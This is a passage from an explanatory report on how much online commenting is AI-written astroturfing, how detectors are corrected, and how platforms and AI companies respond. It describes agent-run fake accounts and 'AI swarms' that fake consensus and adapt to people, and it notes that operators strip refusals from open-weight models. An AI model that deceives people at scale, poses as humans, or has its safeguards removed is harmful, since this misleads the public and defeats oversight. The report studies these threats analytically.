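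true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flagged share of comments is the sum of correct flags (the true share times the sensitivity) and false alarms (the human share times (1 − specificity)). Solving for the true share gives the formula.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% flags 6% of the comments on a site. It wrongly flags 4% of human comments, so the estimated share of AI-written comments is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3%. In 1,000 comments, about 23 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag 21 of them. It would also flag 39 of the 977 human comments, so only about a third of the 60 flagged comments would be AI-written.

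If the specificity is 94%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for the 6%. If it is 99%, the estimate rises to 5.6%. Small errors in specificity matter this much because nearly all the comments are human, and each one could produce a false alarm. Sensitivity matters less. Lowering it from 90% to 70% in the original example only raises the estimate from 2.3% to 3.0%.

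*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun et al., 2024) found that its detector, OSM-Det, wrongly flagged 1.70% of human-written text from Reddit. The detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so false positives could account for all of them. Correcting for false positives gives an AI-written share slightly below zero, which is impossible but consistent with the paper's conclusion that Reddit had almost no AI-written text at the time.

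Other researchers cite the same study for an estimate that models wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024. This appears to be the share of posts the detector flagged, uncorrected for false alarms. If so, the corrected share is about 0.8%, assuming the detector missed almost no model-written posts. Using the share flagged before ChatGPT as the false-alarm rate gives 1.2% instead. Either way, false alarms would make up at least half of the 2.5%.

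People wrote nearly all text from before ChatGPT, so detectors can be checked by counting how often they wrongly flag it as AI-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used this idea on 5.1 million web pages saved between 2019 and August 2026. They combined two detectors and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of website. They estimated that by August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

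This is the most careful of the recent estimates, but it covers web pages, not comments. Most of the pages belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and a business that uses a chatbot to write its home page isn't taking part in a discussion. Detection errors can also depend heavily on language. Binoculars, one of the detectors Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15% of the non-English AI text in a test, so they used it only for English. A detector with the same weakness in Turkish or Polish could make a forum in that language look almost free of AI.

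### AI-written text on Reddit, X and LinkedIn

The largest academic study of AI-written Reddit comments is *Machines in the Crowd?* by La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025). They collected 38 million comments from 51 popular forums between 2022 and 2024, and tested the 9 million that were at least 250 tokens long. They counted a comment as AI-written only if their detector gave a probability of 99% or more.

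AI-written comments never exceeded 1.28% of a month's comments on r/politics, Reddit's main forum for US politics. The monthly peak was 6.33% on r/askscience, 7.69% on r/malefashionadvice and 8.46% on r/teenagers. La Cava and colleagues think political forums had less because people go there to express their own views. That may be true of sincere users, but it doesn't apply to someone running a covert campaign.

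The researchers call their estimate very conservative, and lowering the detection threshold from 99% to 95% doubles it. The additional comments could be AI text that the higher threshold missed or human text wrongly flagged, and the researchers did not correct for either error. Their detector also flagged comments on r/teenagers from before ChatGPT. They attribute these comments to older text generators and say they were repetitive and lacked punctuation. But people may well have written them, since repetitive text is predictable enough to fool a detector.

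The newest figures come from GPTZero and Pangram, two companies that sell AI detectors. Each has a browser extension that scans posts as its users scroll. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, analysed 43 million posts that GPTZero's users scanned on nine platforms between February and October 2026. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analysed about one million items from Pangram users who had agreed to share their data, all longer than 50 words. The two companies flagged similar shares on X and Reddit:

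| Platform | GPTZero, July–October 2026 | Pangram, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | about 26% |
| Facebook | 25% | – |
| X | 13% | 10.0% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 4.4% |
| YouTube | about 5% | – |

The 26% figure for LinkedIn is calculated from other figures Spero reports. Pangram flagged 13.8% of all items, and LinkedIn supplied a third of the items but 62% of the flagged ones. The 26% covers LinkedIn comments as well as posts, which may partly explain why it is lower than GPTZero's figure.

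The agreement on X and Reddit is mildly reassuring, but both samples come from people who chose to install an AI detector and include only what the platforms showed them. One of these users told Bloomberg, in *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), that he won't open posts the tool flags. If a platform adjusts what it shows based on such habits, these users may see less AI-written text than others do.

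Astroturfing often takes place in replies, where Pangram found much less AI text than in posts. It classed 98.1% of Reddit replies as human and flagged 11.6% of the posts that start a thread. Pangram claims to wrongly flag only 0.01% of human text, according to IT之家's *社交媒体超四分之一长文为AI生成，LinkedIn成重灾区* (2026). At that rate, the whole dataset would contain only about 100 false alarms. But if the rate for Reddit replies were 1.9%, false alarms could explain every reply that Pangram didn't class as human. The company also says its detector may be worse at recognising AI text than human text, so the real share could be higher.

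AI-written text seems to have become more common during 2026, though one widely reported figure exaggerates the increase. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that the overall share of text GPTZero flagged as AI-generated rose from about 10% in February to 19% in July and then levelled off. The February figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the July figure also includes YouTube and Facebook, and Facebook has a high share. The rise on LinkedIn alone, from about 30% in March to 42% in July according to Bloomberg, is better evidence, though GPTZero's mix of users could also have changed.

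LinkedIn's high share of AI-written posts is weak evidence of covert campaigns. The site offers AI writing help, and most members post under their own names to impress employers and clients.

### The 2024 US election

AI text was rarer in political posts on X in 2024 than in the 2026 samples. Chen and colleagues classed about 1.4% of texts and 12% of images about the presidential election as AI-generated. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), another paper on the same research, reports a fairly stable daily average of 1.06% for text. A false-alarm rate of just 1% could account for most of the text classed as AI-generated.

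Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, looked for signs of campaigns in the same election, since these may show up only when many messages are considered together. He mixed messages written by GPT into real streams of posts and tested several detectors. The best one used RoBERTa, a small language model often adapted for classifying text. When he grouped the results by user, time and topic, he found the clear patterns of the campaigns he had planted.

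In the real election data, the method detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This doesn't establish what share of election posts a model wrote. A trend can still be more reliable than an estimate of the share, because a detector that wrongly flags a constant 3% of human posts won't produce a rise by itself. But topics change as an election approaches, and detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, so a change in topics could look like a rise in AI-generated content.

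The rise also conflicts with the stable share in *Synthetic Politics*. The two studies used different methods and may not have covered the same posts or weeks. Even if the rise is real, some of it could come from ordinary supporters who started using chatbots to word their posts. Grimme knew who had written the planted campaigns but not who had written the real accounts' posts.

### Comments under European news

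European public broadcasters have studied coordinated commenting on their own Instagram and Facebook pages. For Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, journalists from nine news outlets, including Austria's ORF, France 24 and Germany's Tagesschau, examined at least 17.5 million comments from April 2025 to March 2026. They looked for groups of accounts that posted the same text or hashtags, often within seconds of each other.

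The largest network supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, and posted tens of thousands of comments. Several outlets found the same misspelled hashtag, with a lowercase "l" in place of the capital "I" in "Iran", so people had presumably copied it from a shared source. Most of the outlets that found this network thought the majority of its accounts belonged to real Iranians abroad, though Tagesschau also found a smaller, apparently automated part. Counting all these comments as fake would therefore greatly overstate the deception.

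Other networks were much smaller but more clearly inauthentic:

- More than 200 accounts wished harsh punishment on Iranian demonstrators in identical words, and over 190 of these comments appeared within one minute.
- Of the 414 comments under a post by the German outlet ZDFheute, 153 were the same call for Muslims to take violent revenge on the West.
- More than 180 accounts posted under ORF's news, first criticising Israel's military actions in Gaza and later spreading antisemitic abuse. ORF traced some of them to the page of an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency.

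The investigation gives no overall share of inauthentic comments, and it did not test whether a language model wrote any of them. Identical wording exposed many of the networks, so a campaign that used a model to write a different comment for each account could easily have escaped detection. The outlets' filters had also blocked some offensive comments before the journalists collected the data.

### Russian and Chinese accounts on X

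Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that the number of inauthentic accounts promoting Russia or China on X did not grow from 2024 to 2026, even though language models make text easy to produce, and that these accounts cut their posts by half. Between 5,000 and 11,000 such accounts were active for each country in each of those years.

The accounts also behaved less like simple bots. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six, probably because AI made translation easier. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for pro-Russian accounts and doubled for pro-Chinese ones. Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are using AI to improve their posts rather than to write more of them.

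The company is a US national security contractor that sells this kind of work, so its findings call for some caution. It does publish error rates. On average, its models were right about 86% of the accounts they identified, and they found 83% of those they should have found. If they identified 10,000 accounts, about 8,600 would be correct, and the true total would be about 10,400. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, provided that the accounts in the company's tests resemble those it was looking for on X.

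The steady numbers seem to contradict reports of growing automation, such as the New York Times investigation of accounts run by AI agents. Much of the difference could be due to what Two Six counted. It included only long-lasting accounts on X that at least sometimes posted openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material. It left out accounts that discussed only another country's politics and disposable accounts made for a single story. IntelEye's agents, which posted about the Israeli election, would not have been counted.

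X's figure of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts is at least 18 times Two Six's highest count for China. X may have used a broader definition or included accounts that rarely posted.

Detection could also explain part of the finding. Accounts that post slowly and appear to sleep are harder to identify as bots, so the most advanced ones may be missing from the count. Even so, the study suggests that easy text generation has not led every operator to flood X. The operators may be trying to avoid enforcement, or may have learned that extra posts attract few readers. The typical account in the study got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts.

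### "Half the internet is bots"

Claims that half the internet is bots usually rely on web traffic measurements. Security companies count requests to websites and estimate how many come from bots. These bots include programs that index pages for search engines, check competitors' prices for shops or try stolen passwords, and almost none of them post comments.

Traffic figures don't measure how much of a website's discussion is automated. If a search engine's crawler loads 10,000 pages of a forum in a day, and a person reads 20 pages and writes the only comment, more than 99% of the requests come from software but none of the comments do. A few programs could also write most of a forum's comments while loading very few pages.

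Platform removal counts can overstate how much the removed accounts contribute to online discussion. If a platform removes an operator's 100 accounts every day and the operator replaces them each time, the platform will report 3,000 removals in a month, even though no more than 100 accounts existed at once and some may never have posted. Such a count would also include the more than half a million stockpiled accounts that Meta found in Pakistan, which would have added almost nothing to the discussion.

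The number of fake accounts a platform removes rises when there are more of them, but also when the platform gets better at finding them or operators try to register more often. It falls if the platform cuts its enforcement staff, even as fake accounts become more common. It also leaves out accounts the platform missed.

In October 2026, after Ukraine attacked several data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, some observers noticed that accounts posing as Trump supporters or critics of the EU had suddenly gone quiet. They concluded that the attacks had cut off Russian bots. Deilmann (2026), in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, a blog post for the German campaign group Campact, points out that nobody has shown this with numbers and that many pro-Kremlin networks operate outside Russia.

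A proper test would start with a list of suspected accounts compiled before the attacks. Researchers could then check whether these accounts were more likely to stop posting than similar accounts with no connection to Russia. Without this comparison, people tend to notice the accounts that stopped and forget the ones that continued.

### The range by platform

The figures from GPTZero and Pangram are the broadest recent ones, but neither company publishes error rates that outsiders have checked on its own sample of social media posts. Suppose their detectors wrongly flag between 0% and 2% of human text and catch between 75% and 100% of AI text. These limits are only illustrative, but with the correction formula they give a range for each platform:

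| What the companies scanned | Flagged share | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 26–42% | 24–56% |
| Facebook | 25% | 23–33% |
| X | 10–13% | 8–17% |
| Reddit posts that start a thread | 11.6% | 10–15% |
| YouTube | about 5% | 3–7% |
| Reddit replies | at most 1.9% | 0–3% |

The correction can't account for the unusual mix of users or for the short comments that Pangram skipped, which are the kind many operations post. There are no comparable figures for Instagram or TikTok, where the NATO researchers could easily buy comments.

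AI-written astroturfing is only part of all AI-written text, so these ranges also put an upper limit on how common it can be. If the Reddit figures hold more generally, covert campaigns use models to write at most about 3% of the site's longer replies, and probably far less, because many people use chatbots for their own comments. This limit doesn't apply to campaigns whose comments people write or copy.

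Estimates for inauthentic accounts and coordinated campaigns are much rougher. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that bots were a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics. He may still be right, but his statement predates the agent-run accounts of 2026. Researchers mostly find networks by chance or through tips, according to Axios, so the known networks are a poor guide to the total.

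The share can vary widely, as the European comments show. Even if the pro-Pahlavi network posted 100,000 comments, that would be less than 0.6% of the 17.5 million, and most of its accounts probably belonged to real people. The identical calls for revenge made up 37% of the comments under the single ZDFheute post.

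## Does this activity change public discussion?

A campaign can write a third of the comments under a news post without changing any reader's opinion. To show that it had an effect, researchers need to know who saw the comments and whether the comments changed what those people thought or did. Researchers have this kind of evidence for a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, whose staff wrote the posts themselves. For operations that use language models, people who are concerned mostly argue from what the models make possible, while sceptics mostly point to the poor results of the operations that investigators have caught.

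### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for concern in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. The paper's 22 authors include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions in real time. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

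The core of the argument is that agents are cheap and adaptive, so they can fake a consensus. People take cues from what others seem to think, so whoever controls the agents can steer a discussion. Some of these premises have much more evidence from real platforms than others:

| Premise | Evidence from real platforms | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can run many accounts cheaply | IntelEye's agents ran about 1,000 working accounts | independent data on costs |
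| Agents adapt to what works | little, since the coordination experiments used simulated users | a test with real users |
| Many accounts can make a view look popular | identical comments filled 37% of a ZDFheute thread | a similar case in which agents wrote the comments |
| People follow what looks popular | false upvotes on a news-sharing site attracted real ones | evidence about beliefs |
| Discussion changes as a result | deepfakes and fake news outlets appeared in several 2024 elections | a measured effect |

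A swarm of accounts can't learn much about which messages work if few people read its posts, however fast its software runs. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that, "with sufficient signals", swarms could run millions of small experiments, each comparing two versions of a message, and spread the winners at machine speed. But if one version gets replies from 2% of the people who see it and another from 3%, an operator needs about 3,800 views of each version to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A million such experiments would take more than 7 billion views, though more efficient methods need fewer.

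There is also little evidence that covert accounts can win an audience. Menczer, who found the fox8 botnet with Yang and co-wrote the swarm paper, says in an article carried by the South African technology site Stuff that the bots tricked the platform's recommendation algorithm and gained "significant numbers of followers and influence". But the bots averaged only 74 followers, and about 13 of those were other bots in the network.

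Besides creating apparent consensus, a swarm might persuade people through repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly. Campaigns have long exploited this by pasting the same message in many places, and a language model could reword it each time. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harass journalists and dissidents until they withdraw from the discussion. Operators might also fill the web with text for future language models to learn from. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network repeats articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, so it is probably meant for the software that collects training data.

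The paper says these harms are conditional and predicts they will be worst on platforms that reward coordinated posting and do little to show where posts come from. It also describes trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on accountable news outlets.

### Why sceptics expect little

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that demand and attention, rather than supply, limit the influence of misleading material. The internet already held far more of it than anyone could read, and most people saw little of it because they mainly used established sources. If they are right, a machine that writes more, or writes better, changes little. Tailoring messages to individuals doesn't remove these limits, because the messages still have to reach those individuals and persuade them.

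This argument is stronger for websites than for comments. People have to find a propaganda site, whereas a covert comment appears beneath something they are already reading. In the local thread about closing a street, attention is still scarce, but the operator of the fake accounts can reach readers the newspaper has already attracted.

The operations that investigators have exposed mostly support the sceptics. One ran a news brand called Newstop Africa. According to OpenAI, its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post there got more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel, which used an AI newsreader, did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI had nevertheless in 2024 given the operation a middling rating, Category Three on the Breakout Scale, largely because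 it appeared to have "information partnerships".

Likes and reposts are an incomplete measure too. Most people who read a comment don't react to it, but they may repeat its argument offline weeks later. Low engagement is good evidence that a message didn't spread, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on the people who saw it.

### Who saw the Russian posts in 2016?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again shortly before the November election to see whether their opinions had changed, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected all 1.2 billion posts made during the last eight months of the campaign by the accounts these people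 followed. They searched these for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian, to find which ones could have appeared in each person's feed.

From the sample, they estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. That sounds like enormous influence, but the Russian posts were a small part of what people could see, and a few people received most of them:

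| Source of posts | Average posts per person per day, final month | Share of exposures that went to the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| US politicians | 35 | 37% |
| Russian accounts | 4 | 70% |

In a sample this size, 1% is about 15 people. If the posts were as concentrated in the final month as over the whole period, those 15 people each had about 280 Russian posts a day in their feeds. The least exposed 90% of the sample had about one every 11 days. Strong Republicans, who least needed persuading, were exposed to roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents were.

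Few of the posts people saw came from Russian accounts they followed. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts. Real users therefore did much to spread the posts, as the operators presumably hoped, but mostly to people who already agreed with the content.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Their central estimate was that the posts reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point reduction to a 0.78-point gain.

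This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, that is six points, about the effect of a whole persuasive message in Hackenburg and colleagues' survey experiment. A few tweets in a crowded feed would probably have a much smaller effect, which the study would not have detected. For the vote, the upper end of the interval is about as large as Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, though nothing in the data suggests the effect was that large.

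The study has other limits. The researchers knew which posts were available to people, but not which ones they read. Exposure wasn't randomly assigned, so people who received many Russian posts may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. The study also relies on Twitter's list of Russian accounts and leaves out the hacking of political emails and Russian content on Facebook, which the company estimated 126 million users could have seen over two years.

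Schroeder and colleagues read the same study differently, as an illustration of the limits of an operation that depends on people, who are expensive, slow and able to test only a few ideas. Language models ease those limits, but the Russian operation seems to have suffered more from reaching the wrong people, which writing faster doesn't fix. A swarm would have to win followers among people who don't already agree with it. Menczer reports that this was again by far the most effective tactic in a recent simulation by his group, but a simulation can't show how often real communities would accept the agents.

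Repeating the study for an AI-run campaign would require volunteers willing to share their feeds and a list of the campaign's accounts. It would also need a survey that began before the campaign did, which is hard to arrange when nobody has discovered the campaign yet.

### What the caught operations can't show

Investigators can rate only the operations they find, so published cases can understate how often operations succeed. Suppose 10 of 100 operations change a debate, and investigators catch half of the 90 failures but only one of the 10 successes. They would know of 46 operations and calculate a success rate of about 2%, when the real rate is 10%.

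The bias could also run the other way, because a widely shared story attracts journalists and fact-checkers, who may then find the operation behind it. If investigators caught eight of the 10 successes and 30 of the failures, the success rate would look like 21%, about twice the true figure. Which bias is larger probably depends on how investigators search. OpenAI can find an operation even if nobody reads its posts, so OpenAI's list should include many failures that journalists would never notice. But it misses operators who avoid ChatGPT, and they may be more careful in other ways too.

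When a platform deletes accounts within days, their low engagement partly reflects good enforcement, and the same accounts might have found an audience if the platform had left them up. Low engagement among caught operations therefore does not by itself show that platforms can relax enforcement.

Operators' own accounts are weak evidence of their success. The Russians behind "Dark Clark" took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI warns against taking their claims at face value. An operation may also succeed without anyone recording it. If a real person picks up an argument from a covert comment and repeats it at a council meeting, the operator is unlikely to find out.

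### Comments and planted articles

In the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines", the same people wrote social media comments and placed articles in news outlets, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. Researchers found that the comments got relatively few likes, views or replies, while one outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk reports. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years.

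The ratings exaggerate the contrast somewhat. On the Breakout Scale, a published article can earn a higher rating than a thousand comments even if hardly anyone reads it, and an outlet's 2 million followers don't all read each article. Some placements also required no editor's approval. One fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review. Middle East Monitor is a stronger example, since NPR reported that it published at least 21 articles by four fake authors.

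A Russian forgery spread further still. The operators say that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and the Polish press picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. The operators didn't need a crowd of fake supporters, because the forgery gave real people a reason to restart a quarrel they already cared about.

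Planted articles have an advantage over comments because they benefit from the outlet's readership and reputation. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something he thought they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Language models may therefore be more valuable to foreign operators for getting articles published than for writing more comments.

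### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's output before and after it began using a language model on about 20 September 2023. The date is fairly certain because the site changed abruptly. Until then it had copied articles with only small edits, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From then on it published reworded articles from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

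Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues measured this against a busy period before the change, leaving out the two slow months just before it, which would have inflated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. The operators no longer had to find articles that already had the slant they wanted, because the model could add it to a mainstream story. Some articles still contained the model's notes on the tone it had used, such as "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

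The researchers tested whether quality had suffered by having 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Articles from both periods persuaded readers. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

This is evidence that AI made a real operation more productive with little or no loss of quality. It doesn't show that the extra articles changed public discussion, because the study did not measure how many people read the site. Other things could also have changed in the same weeks, and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 certainly affected the news.

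DC Weekly helped spread at least one successful falsehood, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress. But the site's operators carefully invented stories like this one, and the AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. Additional AI-written articles may have made the false stories more believable, but the site already had a successful method and might have done as well without them.

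### When real opponents look like bots

Exposing an operation can also affect a debate, especially when the company that exposes it has a stake in the outcome. In its June 2026 report on Chinese accounts that criticised data centres, OpenAI described the centres as a foundation of American technological leadership. It also compared the false claims about ChatGPT with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth mining companies. OpenAI acknowledged that the operation had apparently not shifted public opinion.

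A headline can easily drop that qualification. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* presented the campaign as a cause of public opinion, although the article reported that it had gained little traction. The article also cited a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a data centre near their home than a nuclear power plant. A few Chinese accounts that hardly anyone read can't explain opposition on that scale. But a resident who complains about electricity bills now makes the same argument as a known foreign operation, and a developer can cite a report on that operation to dismiss the complaint.

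The AI industry's allies may also have used covert methods. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described a site called The Wire by Acutus, which published articles attacking the industry's critics. A "reporter" named Michael Chen emailed an advocacy group for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee, but the investigation found no public trace of him. The article links the site to a political consultancy and concludes that a super PAC associated with OpenAI appears to be funding it. (A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums.) An AI detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written, according to Tom's Hardware. The investigation's author runs an AI safety organisation, so he also has a side in this dispute. These findings don't make OpenAI's evidence about the Chinese accounts wrong, but they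 are a reason to give operations that favour the industry similar scrutiny.

Schroeder and colleagues expect people to discredit real users by falsely calling them bots, but they give no figures on how often this happens. Real users are open to such accusations because text detectors make mistakes, and people who post a shared slogan, as Reza Pahlavi's supporters did, are easy to mistake for a bot network.

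### Distrust and the work of moderators

Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian operation of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about interference gave people a reason to doubt the election's legitimacy, and the researchers think this may have made some of them more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. They didn't test this, and the effect would be hard to separate from everything else that has reduced trust in American elections. If they are right, an operation can benefit from being caught. Schroeder and colleagues likewise think some operators may welcome exposure.

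When investigators publish a case, they help platforms and researchers find related accounts, but they also bring a much larger audience to a campaign that almost nobody had noticed. They can reduce the harm by reporting the campaign's reach as prominently as its existence.

Distrust isn't always harmful, because a reader who stops treating the number of comments as a measure of public opinion is harder to deceive. It does harm when that reader also stops believing sincere people, or leaves for a private group. Schroeder and colleagues point out that private groups can have better norms and more context, but that their members may meet fewer people who disagree with them.

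The burden on moderators is more immediate, though the evidence comes from individual forums. On r/changemyview, volunteers had to deal with the aftermath of the Zurich experiment. Ordinary users can also be affected. People with sincere questions about peptides or hormone replacement therapy can no longer start threads about them on r/biohackers, because its moderators restricted posts on those topics.

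## How have platforms, AI companies and lawmakers responded?

Banning whole topics from a forum, as r/biohackers did, is a blunt response. Platforms, AI companies and lawmakers also have narrower measures that target the model that writes a comment, the account that posts it, the comment itself, or the people legally responsible for it.

### Refusals, bans and threat reports

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and their investigators close the accounts of people who seem to be running an influence operation. A refusal only helps if the request reveals its purpose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead.

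AI companies can't identify astroturfing from a request for ten short comments about electricity bills, because a sincere campaigner could ask for the same thing. Refusing all such requests would mostly inconvenience honest people. Investigators therefore look at what an account does over time, such as asking for one argument in the voices of a nurse, a student and an investor. This catches more astroturfers, but it also means that company staff or software examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

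A ban interrupts an operation but may not end it. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so losing access to one may not matter much. The evidence from a ban can be more valuable than the ban itself, because platforms can search for the rest of the network if the AI company reports a domain name or a hashtag. Such reports are voluntary. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) urges companies to publish them regularly and to watch for bots that request large volumes of text through an API.

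None of these measures work on an open-weight model that an operator runs privately. The maker receives no record of the requests, has no account to close and can't recall the copies. The operator can also modify the model until it stops refusing requests, as the groups behind the agent-run accounts of 2026 did. If the operator runs the model on rented computers, the hosting company might notice, but only if it checks how they are being used.

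### What the platforms allow

The large platforms generally allow some automation and prohibit deception about who is behind an account. X requires reply bots that use AI to have its approval. Its Authenticity Policy covers coordinated inauthentic behavior. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that X cited this policy when it suspended 13,000 accounts before the US midterm elections. X linked the accounts to Iran, China and Russia but did not say how many came from each.

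Meta's rules also concern behaviour more than automation. Kunst and colleagues cite research showing that Meta has narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior over time, from people and organisations in general to "adversarial threat actors". A domestic campaign could therefore escape enforcement if its supporters post AI-written text from their own accounts, even though readers can't see who is directing it.

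Enforcement also affects people who have broken no rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also doesn't measure how often a removal is a mistake. If Meta removed 0.5% of all content and a tenth of those removals were wrong, only 0.05% of content would be wrongly removed.

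### Reddit's human checks

After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised to check that users are human, according to Social Media Today. The checks he announced in March 2026 apply only to accounts that look automated, for instance because they write posts unusually fast, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Accounts that fail may face restrictions.

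For now, people pass the check with Face ID or a passkey, a secret key on a device that the owner unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Reddit learns that somebody unlocked the device, but not who. This protects anonymity, but one person can hold many passkeys, so the check can't show that each account belongs to a different person. A worker in a phone farm could pass it on one phone after another. The check still makes fully automated accounts more expensive to run, because somebody has to be available whenever Reddit asks.

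Reddit began showing an "[App]" label on the profiles of automated accounts that follow its rules on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Developers get the label by registering their bots, and it helps readers recognise those accounts as automated. Covert operators have no reason to register, so an account without the label may still be a bot.

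Reddit still lets people use AI to write their posts, although individual forums can set stricter rules. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, CEO Steve Huffman called the practice annoying but part of how people will communicate. He said Reddit's aim was to ensure "there is a real, live human behind the accounts you're seeing". This policy is sensible for honest users, but Reddit would have to rely on its other rules to stop a hired commenter who posts AI-written praise all day.

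### Showing where an account is based

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where each account is based and how often it has changed its username. Users soon found popular accounts that presented themselves as American patriots but apparently posted from Eastern Europe, Africa or South Asia. Many of their operators may have wanted a share of X's advertising revenue rather than political influence, and a foreign location doesn't establish who pays for an account.

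An operator can use a VPN to disguise the location X displays for an account, though X warns readers when it suspects this. Honest people also use VPNs, and a traveller or emigrant may look like an impostor. Displaying a country can endanger dissidents, so X lets users show a broad region instead.

X's location display has not stopped foreign operators from posing as Americans. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that the research firm Graphika found probably Chinese accounts posing as US voters on X almost a year after the display was introduced. One seemed to replace an account that X had already removed. Another had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika couldn't tell whether somebody had hijacked that account or its owner had sold it, and a location display wouldn't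 show which had happened.

### How to prove that someone is one person

Proof-of-personhood schemes are designed to limit the number of accounts per person without revealing anyone's identity. Reddit has said it is considering one of them, World ID.

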